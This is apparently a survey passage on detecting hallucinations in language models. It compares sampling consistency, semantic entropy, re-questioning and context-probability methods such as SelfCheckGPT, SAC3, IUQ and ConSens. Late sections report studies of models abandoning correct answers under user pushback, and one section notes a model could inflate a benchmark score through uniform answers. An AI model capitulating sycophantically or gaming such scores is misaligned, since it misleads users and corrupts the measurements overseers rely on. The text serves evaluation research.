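Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1874. Five further samples give the years 1874, 1874, 1874, 1878 and 1881. Two of the five samples fail to support the answer, so the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT gives 2/5, or 0.4. The samples form three clusters with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95 nats.

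With five samples, the entropy can be at most ln 5, or 1.61, which happens when all five differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.59. Small changes to the example show that the two methods measure different things:

| Main answer | Five samples | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 1874, 1874, 1874, 1878, 1881 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
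| 1874 | 1874, 1874, 1874, 1878, 1878 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 1878 | 1874, 1874, 1874, 1878, 1881 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the two samples that differ from the main answer agree with each other. This lowers the entropy but doesn't change the SelfCheckGPT score, which depends only on whether each sample supports the main answer. In the third row, the main answer is one the model rarely gives. The SelfCheckGPT score doubles, but the entropy stays the same because it is calculated without the main answer.

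*A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) distinguishes between uncertainty, confidence and consistency. It defines uncertainty as a property of the problem, namely how widely the possible answers spread, regardless of what the model said on a particular occasion. Confidence is a property of a single answer, and consistency is a relation between at least two outputs. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty, so it can be used to warn users that a question is risky. SelfCheckGPT measures how consistent one particular text is with the samples, so it can also show which sentence to doubt.

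The scores also depend on the exact formula. Kuhn and colleagues approximated the entropy by averaging −ln P(c) over the clusters with equal weight, which would give 1.24 in the first row instead of 0.95. Thresholds from one implementation may therefore not suit another.

### How well semantic entropy finds wrong answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar tested OPT, a family of open models, on two sets of about 8,000 questions each. TriviaQA contains trivia questions without any source text, while CoQA contains questions about a supplied paragraph. The largest model's ten samples per question had an average of 3.89 different meanings when its answer to a TriviaQA question was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. For CoQA the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Simply counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66.

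CoQA comes closer than the other dataset to testing faithfulness, because the answer should come from the paragraph. Even when the model was wrong, its samples varied less on CoQA, probably because they all drew on the same text.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar checked the clustering step by labelling 300 outputs by hand for equivalence of meaning. The NLI model's decisions were right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, exceeded 0.3. That rule can badly inflate a detector's results, as *The Illusion of Progress* found for perplexity. It should inflate them less on TriviaQA, where the reference is usually a word or a short phrase, and the results held up when they tried other rules, including exact matching.

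Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on sentence-length answers. They combined six open models with five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. GPT-4 decided whether each answer matched the reference, after its decisions were checked against human ones. Over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wording, 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states, and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy's AUROC varied little between model families and sizes, from 0.78 to 0.81.

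A metric with an AUROC of 0.79 is useful for deciding which answers to check or withhold, but any threshold that does not flag most correct answers will also miss many errors.

The test also provides little evidence about faithfulness to a context, because it measures parametric knowledge. Some of the questions come from datasets with source passages, but the researchers withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

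### Only arbitrary errors

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues limit the method to detecting what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the model sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D, although the instructions are identical. The method does not cover consistent errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning or deliberate deception. *HalluScan* goes further and takes low semantic entropy to suggest that an answer has a factual basis, but low entropy shows only that the model's answers agree in meaning.

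The tests, however, count every wrong answer as an error, arbitrary or not, so the researchers consider the 0.790 a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a major category of error, because a trained classifier could in principle detect other kinds too and still did worse. This is plausible but not conclusive. The classifier was trained on only 400 examples per dataset, so its weakness may be due more to limited training than to the kinds of error the models made.

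### From short answers to long passages

Entropy over meanings works best when each answer makes one claim. Two biographies of the same person almost never mean exactly the same thing, so each would form its own cluster and the entropy would always be at its maximum. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues deal with this by turning a passage into questions:

1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
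2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times.
4. The method computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim together, then averages over the six questions.

Asking specific questions largely avoids the problem of omission. A sampled biography may omit where someone studied, but an answer to "Where did she study?" has to name a place or indicate that the place is unknown. If more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the method sets the entropy to its maximum. The questions sometimes miss the main content of a claim, which the researchers identify as the procedure's main source of errors.

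A test of semantic entropy used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of the 150 claims, 45 were judged false by hand. Semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The set is small, though, and claims about the same person are not independent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

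Clustering can also be too strict. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the other way round, so the method put the answers in different clusters and wrongly predicted a confabulation. For the biographies, the researchers relaxed the rule so that two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would put the two BSkyB answers in the same cluster. But "1998" would also match "5 May 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998", so the clusters can depend on which answer comes first.

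### Scoring single facts

SelfCheckGPT gives one score to a whole sentence, even if the sentence contains one false detail among several true ones. Sawczyn and colleagues designed FactSelfCheck to score each fact separately. A language model extracts facts from the main response as triples, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). One version of the method extracts triples from every sample as well and uses the formula

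H(f) = 1 − (number of samples that contain fact f) / (number of samples).

If three of five samples contain the fact, H is again 0.4. This frequency version needs exact matches, so different wordings of a fact can count as disagreement. A second version uses a language model to check whether each sample's triples support the fact, and a third, FactSelfCheck-Text, uses one to check whether the sample's full text does. A sentence's score is either the average or the highest of its facts' scores. Using the highest worked better, as expected if a single false fact makes a sentence false.

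FactSelfCheck-Text was slightly worse than the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT on whole sentences in the GPT-3 biographies, with a PR-AUC of 92.45 against 93.60. It did better on single facts, scoring 93.41 against 86.18, but SelfCheckGPT was at a disadvantage there because it had to give each fact the average score of the sentences that contained it. GPT-4o labelled the 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia.

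Errors are again very common in this set, which favors flagging almost everything. With thresholds chosen for the best results on the same data, FactSelfCheck-Text caught 3,530 of 3,705 false facts but also flagged 832 of the 1,783 true ones, almost half. SelfCheckGPT, the coarser method, caught about as many false facts but flagged 1,213 true ones.

On FavaMultiSamples, the frequency version has the highest score, 48.52 against 46.91 for SelfCheckGPT, but tied scores may have inflated it. When the task is to identify true sentences instead, the frequency version gets 80.21, only slightly better than the 78.30 of random guessing, while SelfCheckGPT gets 88.39. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues themselves note that a detector which gives every sentence the same score can achieve a high PR-AUC. This can happen because common software joins the points of the curve with straight lines. A constant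 score would then earn (1 + 0.217) / 2, or about 61 out of 100, on this dataset, more than any real method in the test. The frequency version probably produces many tied scores because exact matches are rare.

Detailed scores may also help with corrections. In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the GPT-3 biographies from its own knowledge. Without hints, 23% of its sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. The reported 35.5% increase from the list of facts is relative to the result without hints, and 64% of the sentences were still false.

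### How many samples, and at what cost

More samples give a steadier score. If each sample has a 60% chance of supporting a sentence, the expected SelfCheckGPT score is 0.4. With five samples, the standard error is 0.22, so scores of 0.2 and 0.6 would both be unremarkable. With 20 samples, it is 0.11. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so each additional sample helps less.

In experiments, adding samples helps less as their number grows. On GPT-3 biographies, the prompt version's correlation with human scores rose from 76.47 with four samples to 78.32 with 20. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues found large gains up to about five samples and small ones after that. Semantic entropy used ten samples for short answers. Temperature also matters, because nearly identical samples provide little information and very random ones contain more errors. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar got the best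 results at 0.5, although the later study used a temperature of 1 and found the method not particularly sensitive to such settings.

The exception is FavaMultiSamples, where detection of false sentences got worse as the number of samples grew. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues suggest that scores based on few samples exaggerate the risk of hallucination, and that more samples make the scores more conservative and better calibrated. But lowering all the scores together would not change the PR-AUC, which depends only on their order. Tied scores may be part of the explanation here too, since a score based on one or two samples can take only a few values.

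Comparing the samples can cost more than generating them. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT calls the judge once for every pair of sentence and sample. For the 1,908 sentences and 20 samples of the original test, that makes 38,160 calls, which cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT at the prices of the time. A typical passage from that set has eight sentences and 23 facts. With 20 samples, checking it would take 160 calls with SelfCheckGPT, 470 with FactSelfCheck-Text and 30 with the frequency version. SelfCheckGPT's NLI version avoids these calls by using a small specialised model. Semantic entropy for short answers also takes little computation once the samples exist, but the procedure for long passages requires 18 new answers for each claim.

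Another way to save money is to estimate semantic entropy without drawing samples. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which are meant to do this by reading a model's internal states. Customers of a closed commercial service cannot use these probes because they lack access to those states.

### Results on newer models and tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from older models and questions about facts. Results from later, broader benchmarks are less encouraging. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, on recent Llama and Qwen models. Its 17 datasets range from question answering and summaries to code and the use of software tools. Detectors' performance depended on both the task and the model, and gathering the evidence, such as extra samples, often took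 most of the computation. An AUROC from trivia questions is therefore a poor guide to how a method will do on summaries or code.

*BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark and 0.579 for the best of several stand-ins for SelfCheckGPT, both only slightly better than guessing. The 0.790 reported in 2024 therefore doesn't carry over to every setting. These figures alone don't show that the methods have stopped working, because the paper introduces a competing detector and its stand-ins may do worse than the original SelfCheckGPT.

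SelfCheckGPT is also used to rate models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes it as one of seven hallucination tests in a platform that has assessed more than 120 models. The hallucination score is the unweighted average of the seven. Other tests in the group check answers against known facts or a supplied context, but on this one a model scores better when its sampled answers agree with each other. A model could therefore raise its overall score a little by giving more uniform answers, without becoming more accurate.

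Long texts bring a further difficulty, because one error can lead to the next. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of consecutive false claims in texts by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first, although there were almost four times as many later claims as first ones. He attributes this to the model's uncertainty rising when it first invents something and then quickly subsiding, since the invention is now part of the text it is continuing. If a biography has already placed someone at the wrong university, the model may then name a professor there with little uncertainty. Lower entropy makes these later claims harder to detect unless the entropy of true claims falls by as much.

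The effect on a detector may depend on what text the model is given when it generates the samples. The procedure for GPT-4 biographies includes the text written so far with each question, so an earlier error could influence all the new answers. SelfCheckGPT generates every sample from the original prompt, so its samples don't contain the first error unless the model repeats it. This should give the method a better chance of catching the claims that follow from that error.

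## Asking again: a model's new answers against its earlier ones

Further samples can test a claim only if they happen to mention it. A more direct method is to take a statement from the model's text and prompt the model on the same point again. Farquhar and colleagues do this for long passages, but they measure how much the answers vary. Other methods check whether the new answers contradict the original statement. These methods differ in how much of the earlier text the model is given when it answers, which affects how to interpret a contradiction.

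### Filling the same gap twice

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) looked for pairs of sentences in which a model contradicted itself. Two sentences can contradict each other only if they concern the same fact, so the method has to make the model write about the same fact twice.

The model writes an encyclopedia-style description of a topic. A small extraction program reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object. The model then receives the text before that sentence, together with the subject and relation, and writes a new sentence that supplies the missing object. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States. Given the opening of the description and the gap "He; was born; _", it wrote that he was born in 1960. Freeman was born in 1957, so both sentences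 are false.

The prompt needs to keep the model on the same topic while leaving it free to give a different answer. The gap-filling prompt produced contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. Asking the model to continue the text produced them for 5.1%, because the new sentence was often about something else. Asking it to rephrase the original sentence produced them for only 0.2%, since a rephrasing is supposed to keep the meaning.

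To detect a contradiction, a judge model reads the earlier text and the two sentences, explains whether the sentences conflict, and then answers yes or no. With ChatGPT as both writer and judge, explaining before answering raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 73.1% to 83.7%.

A real contradiction between two sentences proves that at least one is false, without any outside source. This is stronger evidence than a high SelfCheckGPT score, which may only reflect omissions. But the proof holds only if both sentences use their words in the same sense. In another pair, ChatGPT called the PlayStation 4 the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles and then the fourth. It is the fourth PlayStation and belongs to the eighth generation of game consoles in general, so a small change to the first sentence would have made both true.

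A contradiction also doesn't show which sentence is wrong. Human annotators labelled both sentences false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. If the error in each remaining pair was equally likely to be in either sentence, the original was false about 82% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because the annotators labelled a sentence false if they found no support for it online. They could not verify the contradictory information in 35.2% of the pairs, and these pairs could account for more than half of the 63.1%.

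The table shows how often each model contradicted itself, and how well ChatGPT's verdicts matched the human labels. The test used 360 descriptions of 30 subjects. Two people labelled each item, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.83 and 0.89.

| Writer | Sentences with a contradiction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
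| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 72.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 74.4% | 83.2% | 78.6% |

These scores measure how well the judge recognises contradictions, which is easier than finding false sentences. If the model fills the gap with the same false date, the judge has no contradiction to find, and the missed error does not lower the recall in the table.

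GPT-4 was better than ChatGPT at detecting contradictions in ChatGPT's text, with an F1 of 86.5%. But it found only 65.7% of the contradictions in its own text, while ChatGPT found 79.7% of them. Mündler and colleagues note that GPT-4's contradictions are often subtle, but that alone would not explain why a weaker model found more of them. A model may be more likely to reconcile two statements that it wrote itself.

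The method also works on short answers. ChatGPT contradicted itself on 18.2% of 1,500 factual questions, and on 12.7% when it also received retrieved passages. The remaining contradictions often arose because the passages were irrelevant or lacked the answer. In those cases, the contradiction indicated that the context did not settle the question, not that the model had ignored the context.

### Changing the question or the model

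*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of error that plain resampling misses. In a question-level error, the model repeatedly gives a wrong answer to one wording of a question but may answer another wording correctly. In a model-level error, one model is consistently wrong where a different model is right.

The paper's main example is the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" GPT-3.5 answered no, saying that 3691 was divisible by 7 and 13. The model also answered no in two further samples, although in one it gave the divisors as 7 and 19. The number is prime, and dividing it by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. A check that compares only the yes-or-no answers finds perfect agreement, although the changing divisors might have raised suspicion. When asked instead "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", the model correctly answered yes.

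SAC3 automates this. The model writes ten rewordings of the question, discards any that it doesn't judge equivalent to the original, and answers the rest. A second model answers the original question and the rewordings. A judge then compares each new question and answer with the original pair. It has to see the questions as well, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. A match counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1, and the final score is

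Z = Q + λ(M + QM).

Q is the average for the first model's answers to the rewordings. For the second model, M is the result for its answer to the original question, and QM is the average for its answers to the rewordings. The weight λ is normally 1. In the example, all the new answers in these three groups say that 3691 is prime, so the score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the maximum, while plain resampling gives 0.

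Rewording alone had an AUROC of 0.994 on 500 questions about prime numbers, compared with 0.659 for resampling. On 500 questions about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, the figures were 0.997 and 0.561. These results are much less impressive than they look, because the right answer is always yes in the first set, where every number is prime, and always no in the second. The wrong answers came from a template. A model that said yes to every reworded question about primes would score perfectly without checking any of the numbers, and it would also wrongly flag every correct "no" about a number that isn't prime.

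Two sets of hand-labelled answers to open questions provide a better test. The figures below are AUROCs. The first model is GPT-3.5, and the second is Guanaco, an open model with 33 billion parameters.

| Questions | Resampling | Rewording | Second model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.772 |

Rewording the question adds about seven points on both sets, but the benefit of adding a second model depends on that model's knowledge of the subject. Guanaco helped on HotpotQA, where it did better than GPT-3.5, but gave no improvement over rewording alone on Natural Questions. On a set of questions about senators where every answer was wrong, adding it lowered the share of wrong answers caught from 97.0% to 85.6%, because it declined to answer many of the questions. Since a second model is an outside source,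 this part of SAC3 does not compare a model with itself.

A related method, *LM vs LM* (2023), replaces the fixed rewordings with a cross-examination. Over several turns, an examiner model generates questions for the model that made a claim and checks the answers for conflicts with that claim.

### Asking without the earlier text

New questions can also help with long answers, in which one error often leads to others. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect and supplied a firm, a tower and two awards to match. Resampling gave this false claim fairly good support, since three of five sampled biographies agreed with it.

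IUQ, short for Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification, questions the model about each claim separately:

1. The model writes five long answers to the same request.
2. It splits each answer into small factual claims.
3. For each claim, it writes up to three questions that the claim answers.
4. It answers each question several times in a new session, which contains the original request but not the long answer.
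5. It estimates how far, from 0 to 1, the new answers contradict the claim and the claims before it.

If claim c has n questions with estimated contradictions X₁ to X_n, its faithfulness is

F(c) = 1 − (X₁ + … + X_n) / n.

When asked for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated how much each answer contradicted the claim that he was an Irish architect at 0.5, 1 and 1. The average is 0.83, so the claim has a faithfulness of 0.17. The first rating is strange, because "architect" doesn't contradict the claim. A rating of 0 would have doubled the faithfulness to 0.33. These ratings are also model output, so they can add errors.

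The score also fails to flag some invented facts. One of Byrne's fictional awards scored 0.72 for faithfulness because the new answers named other awards, which don't contradict it, since a person can win several. But only one of the five biographies supported this award. Checking agreement between samples gave a better warning than asking new questions did for this award, though the reverse was true for his profession.

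IUQ combines the two signals. It starts with the share of samples that support a claim and adjusts it for unfaithfulness, including that of earlier claims. The weight for claim i is

W(c_i) = Σ (1 − F(c_j)) e^(−λ(i − j)),

where the sum runs over all claims j up to i and λ controls how quickly the influence of earlier claims fades. Byrne's second claim has a faithfulness of 0.40. With λ = 1, chosen here for illustration, its weight is 0.60 + 0.83 × 0.37, or 0.91, so about a third of the weight comes from the false profession. The published formula then multiplies W by the support to get the uncertainty, which would make a widely supported claim more uncertain than an unsupported one. The accompanying explanation implies the opposite, that unfaithfulness should reduce the credit a claim gets from its support.

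### Why the earlier text matters

Mündler and colleagues' gap-filling method keeps the preceding sentences in the prompt. If a biography first describes Byrne as an architect, every later prompt includes that description, and the new sentences will probably agree with it.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more often a model can change its answer when its first answer is hidden. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then read advice that supposedly came from another model, which could agree, disagree or be blank, before making a final choice. The researchers either showed the model its first answer or replaced the answer with "xx". The model changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it could not.

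When the advice was blank, the model never changed an answer it could see, but the published averages imply that it changed about 12% of the hidden ones. A test that kept the first answer visible would have missed all of this instability. Simple copying doesn't explain why the model kept its visible answers, because it usually rejected a planted wrong answer in a very easy task.

A model seems more likely to stick with an earlier answer when the text of that answer is longer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked recent commercial models about short moral scenarios and planted answers that each model gave only occasionally. When asked again without pushback, the models returned to their usual answer about half as often as they would have without the planted one. When the planted answer included a rationale, they did so 37% to 40% as often.

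These results support a distinction between consistency with the earlier text and faithfulness to the model's own knowledge. A claim is faithful in this sense if it matches what the model answers without the earlier text. The details of Byrne's architecture career fit together well but often conflict with the new answers. A sentence returning him to car design would have conflicted with the earlier text but might still have matched the model's knowledge.

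However, calling a few new answers the model's "knowledge" overstates what they show. None of the three answers about Byrne's profession was right. When asked about his awards without the biography, the model named an architecture medal all three times. The need to keep one text coherent therefore does not fully explain why the model called him an architect.

Neither property is the same as faithfulness to a document. Suppose a model correctly reports what the false passage about magnetic wood says. If the new session leaves out the passage, the model will probably answer from its training, and its faithful first answer will look like a fabrication. A test of faithfulness to a document has to remove the model's own text but keep the document in the new session.

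### How much IUQ adds

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 other topics. GPT-4o labelled the claims true or false with the help of Wikipedia, so the results don't measure agreement with people. On the biographies, IUQ had an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.833 for support between samples alone. On the other topics, the figures were 0.740 and 0.723. The gain is modest given that IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than an earlier method based on graphs of claims and samples.

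A further experiment was meant to show that the gain comes from checking new answers against the preceding text. It instead compared the answers with the claims that came after the one in question. Averaged over the six models, this version kept a little under half of the gain on both datasets. But it also left out the claim itself, which the normal version includes, so the loss may have come from that omission rather than from using later text instead of earlier text.

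### Other reasons for a changed answer

A new answer can differ because the question has more than one right answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July and Arthur Meighen held it afterwards, so both names are correct.

Nan and colleagues selected questions on which a model's ten answers varied widely, and had another model decide whether the cause was ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. They then clarified each question and asked it again. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, a set with many ambiguous questions, the entropy of the answers fell by 37% when the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 24% when it was missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5 on school science questions, the two drops were much closer, at 28% and 24%. Some of the drop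 in every group is probably regression to the mean, since the questions were chosen for their high entropy.

The amount of disagreement between answers doesn't show its cause. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers, even if the model answers correctly. Underspecified questions can instead lower the scores, because a model may choose one interpretation and repeat it. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that even a combination of uncertainty scores can't distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge.

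In IUQ, removing the earlier text keeps the model's previous claims from influencing its new answers, but it can also remove details that made a question clear. For example, "What award has Rory received?" is much vaguer than a question about a particular prize in a particular year.

A changed answer may also be a correction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions. After every answer, right or wrong, Lee told the model that the answer didn't seem right and asked if it was sure. The table shows results for two of the models on 1,000 questions each. The last column, calculated here from the published rates, gives corrections as a share of all switches between right and wrong answers.

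| Model and reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Switches where the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | 59% |

About a third of the first answers were wrong. A switch after a long reply is therefore limited evidence against the first answer, and a switch after a short reply is even weaker evidence. The last column excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise its values somewhat.

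When a model corrects itself, its first answer was wrong, so a detector would be right to flag that answer. But the correction itself is not a fault. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that gives up a right answer without new information from one that corrects a wrong answer after receiving evidence. A metric that rewards models for never changing their answers would penalise both changes.

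User pressure is the most troublesome cause of changed answers, because it can make a model drop an answer it had good reason to give. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pushback, but reached the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time when they had started with a wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues report that when Gemma 3 could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence in that answer about 2.6 times as much as the advice's stated reliability justified.

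More capable models differ widely in how they respond when their answers are disputed. Huang and Zhang gave several models arithmetic problems with known answers and then disputed the results. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and gave up far more wrong answers than right ones. When a user stated the opposite opinion, Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, mostly switched without showing work and abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A changed answer would therefore be good evidence of an initial error in Sonnet 4.6 but poor evidence of one in Haiku 4.5.

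When a model changes its answer under pressure, the change can partly reflect doubt that was already there, rather than compliance alone. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models were more likely to give way to counterarguments when their first answers had contained more hedging. However, high confidence does not always prevent a change. In Lee's test with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

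These rates come from deliberate challenges and don't apply directly to gap-filling, SAC3 or IUQ, which use neutral questions. They are more relevant to tests in which a model is shown its answer and asked whether it is sure. Huang and Zhang run every conversation a second time without the challenge and subtract the changes that occur anyway. A check for unfaithfulness could use the same control to separate an answer's instability from the effect of questioning it.

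## ConSens: scoring one answer with its context and without it

A model may give the same answer every time because a supplied document contains it, or because it learned the answer in training. Repeating the prompt can't distinguish these cases. A more direct method keeps the answer fixed, computes the probability a language model assigns to it with and without the document in the prompt, and treats the difference as the document's influence. KoLA also varies the input, but it compares two texts rather than two probabilities of the same text.

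*CONSENS* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a score for open-book question answering, where a model should answer from the documents it receives.

### From probabilities to a score

ConSens needs an evaluator, a language model whose word probabilities are available. It works in four steps:

1. The evaluator reads the context, the question and the finished answer, and computes the probability p of each word in the answer, given everything before it.
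2. ConSens drops words that also occur in the question and function words such as "the" and "and", because the context should hardly affect their probabilities.
3. It averages 1/p over the remaining words. The result is P_C, the perplexity with the context.
4. It repeats the calculation with an empty context to get P_E.

The score is then

ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r = ln(P_E / P_C).

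This simplifies to (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C), which lies between −1 and 1. A score near 1 means the context made the answer far more probable, and a negative score means the context made it less probable.

Perplexity normally comes from averaging the logarithms of the word probabilities. Averaging 1/p instead, where p is a word's probability, lets the least probable word dominate. In an example from Vankov and colleagues, the answer describes David Baker as a biochemist and computational biologist. Without context, 1/p is about 4,800 for "biochemist", 7,100 for "computational" and 1.6 for "biologist", so the last word has almost no effect. A sentence about Baker's work on designing proteins lowers the two large values to below 300, and the score is 0.91. A sentence about a footballer of the same name raises the value for "biochemist" to 234,000, and the score drops to about −0.9.

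Two invented questions show how the score differs between an answer taken from the context and one recalled from memory. One answer is Joan Mercer, the editor of a village newsletter that appears in no model's training data, and the other is William Shakespeare, the author of *Hamlet*. Where a cell has two probabilities, they are for the first name and the surname, in that order.

| Answer | Context | p without context | p with context | P_E | P_C | ConSens |
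|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan Mercer | Names her as editor | 0.002, 0.001 | 0.80, 0.90 | 750 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| William Shakespeare | Theatre opening hours | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.19 | −0.02 |
| William Shakespeare | Names him as author | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.05 |

The scores in the top two rows are as they should be. But in the bottom row, the answer agrees completely with the context and still scores close to zero, because the evaluator already gave it a probability near 1 without the context. P_C can't fall below 1, so the score can't exceed (P_E − 1) / (P_E + 1). For a one-word answer, this limit is 0.98 if the evaluator gives the answer a probability of 0.01 without the context, 0.33 if the probability is 0.5, and 0.05 if it is 0.9.

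### Three experiments with constructed labels

Vankov and colleagues tested ConSens without human raters. They built each item so that they knew in advance which score should be higher.

The first experiment used WikiEval, a set of questions with Wikipedia excerpts and two ChatGPT answers each, one written with the excerpt and one without it. Answers written with the excerpt scored 0.83 on average, and those written without it scored −0.34. For the second experiment, GPT-4o wrote 657 questions, each about two consecutive sentences in a biomedical abstract, and answered them from the full abstract. The same answers averaged 0.95 with the full abstract and 0.27 after the researchers deleted those two sentences. In the third experiment, the researchers put three abstracts in the prompt and removed them one at a time. Removing the relevant abstract gave the lowest score in 89% of cases.

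The table compares the AUROC of ConSens with that of a judge and a similarity measure. The judge, a commercial metric, uses GPT-4 Turbo to list the main points of an answer and check each against the context. The similarity measure compares numerical representations of the answer and the context.

| Contrast | ConSens | Judge | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written with or without the excerpt | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
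| Abstract with or without the key sentences | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Three abstracts with or without the relevant one | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

These are good results for an evaluator with only about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B. However, the second and third experiments score the same answers against different contexts, so they test whether ConSens can detect missing evidence, not whether it can identify an unfaithful answer. The first experiment compares different answers, but ChatGPT probably reused phrases from the excerpt when it was given one, which would make that answer easier to recognise.

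ConSens also scores answers with a different model from the one that wrote them. It compares the probabilities Llama assigns to an answer with and without the context, and a user has to infer from this comparison that the context influenced GPT-4o in the same way. Using a separate evaluator lets ConSens check text from a commercial service that doesn't provide its probabilities.

Vankov and colleagues chose a small evaluator because of evidence that small models follow a context more readily. Small models also know less, so the context can raise an answer's probability more. In the third experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 as the evaluator grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, as expected if larger models already know more biomedicine. But the AUROC hardly changed in the second experiment, so this is only weak evidence that the evaluator's knowledge matters.

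### Earlier contrasts for summaries

Researchers first used probability contrasts to check whether summaries agree with their source articles. The simplest approach treated a summary's probability given its article as a sign of faithfulness. This also rewards familiar wording, because a model assigns higher probability to fluent text whatever the article says.

*CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022) reduced this effect by keeping the article in both conditions. It compares the probability of each summary word given the article with its probability given both the article and the summary. Including the summary raises the probability only slightly for a word that follows from the article, but much more for an unsupported one. If the probability rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the difference in logarithms is 0.25. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.80, the difference is 4.38, and CoP treats the word as suspect.

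One example compares a clumsy but accurate summary that repeats the phrase "in the republic of Ireland" with a fluent but inaccurate one in which Uganda drew a football match with Uganda. CoCo, an earlier method that hides part of the article, rated the inaccurate summary higher, while CoP ranked the two correctly.

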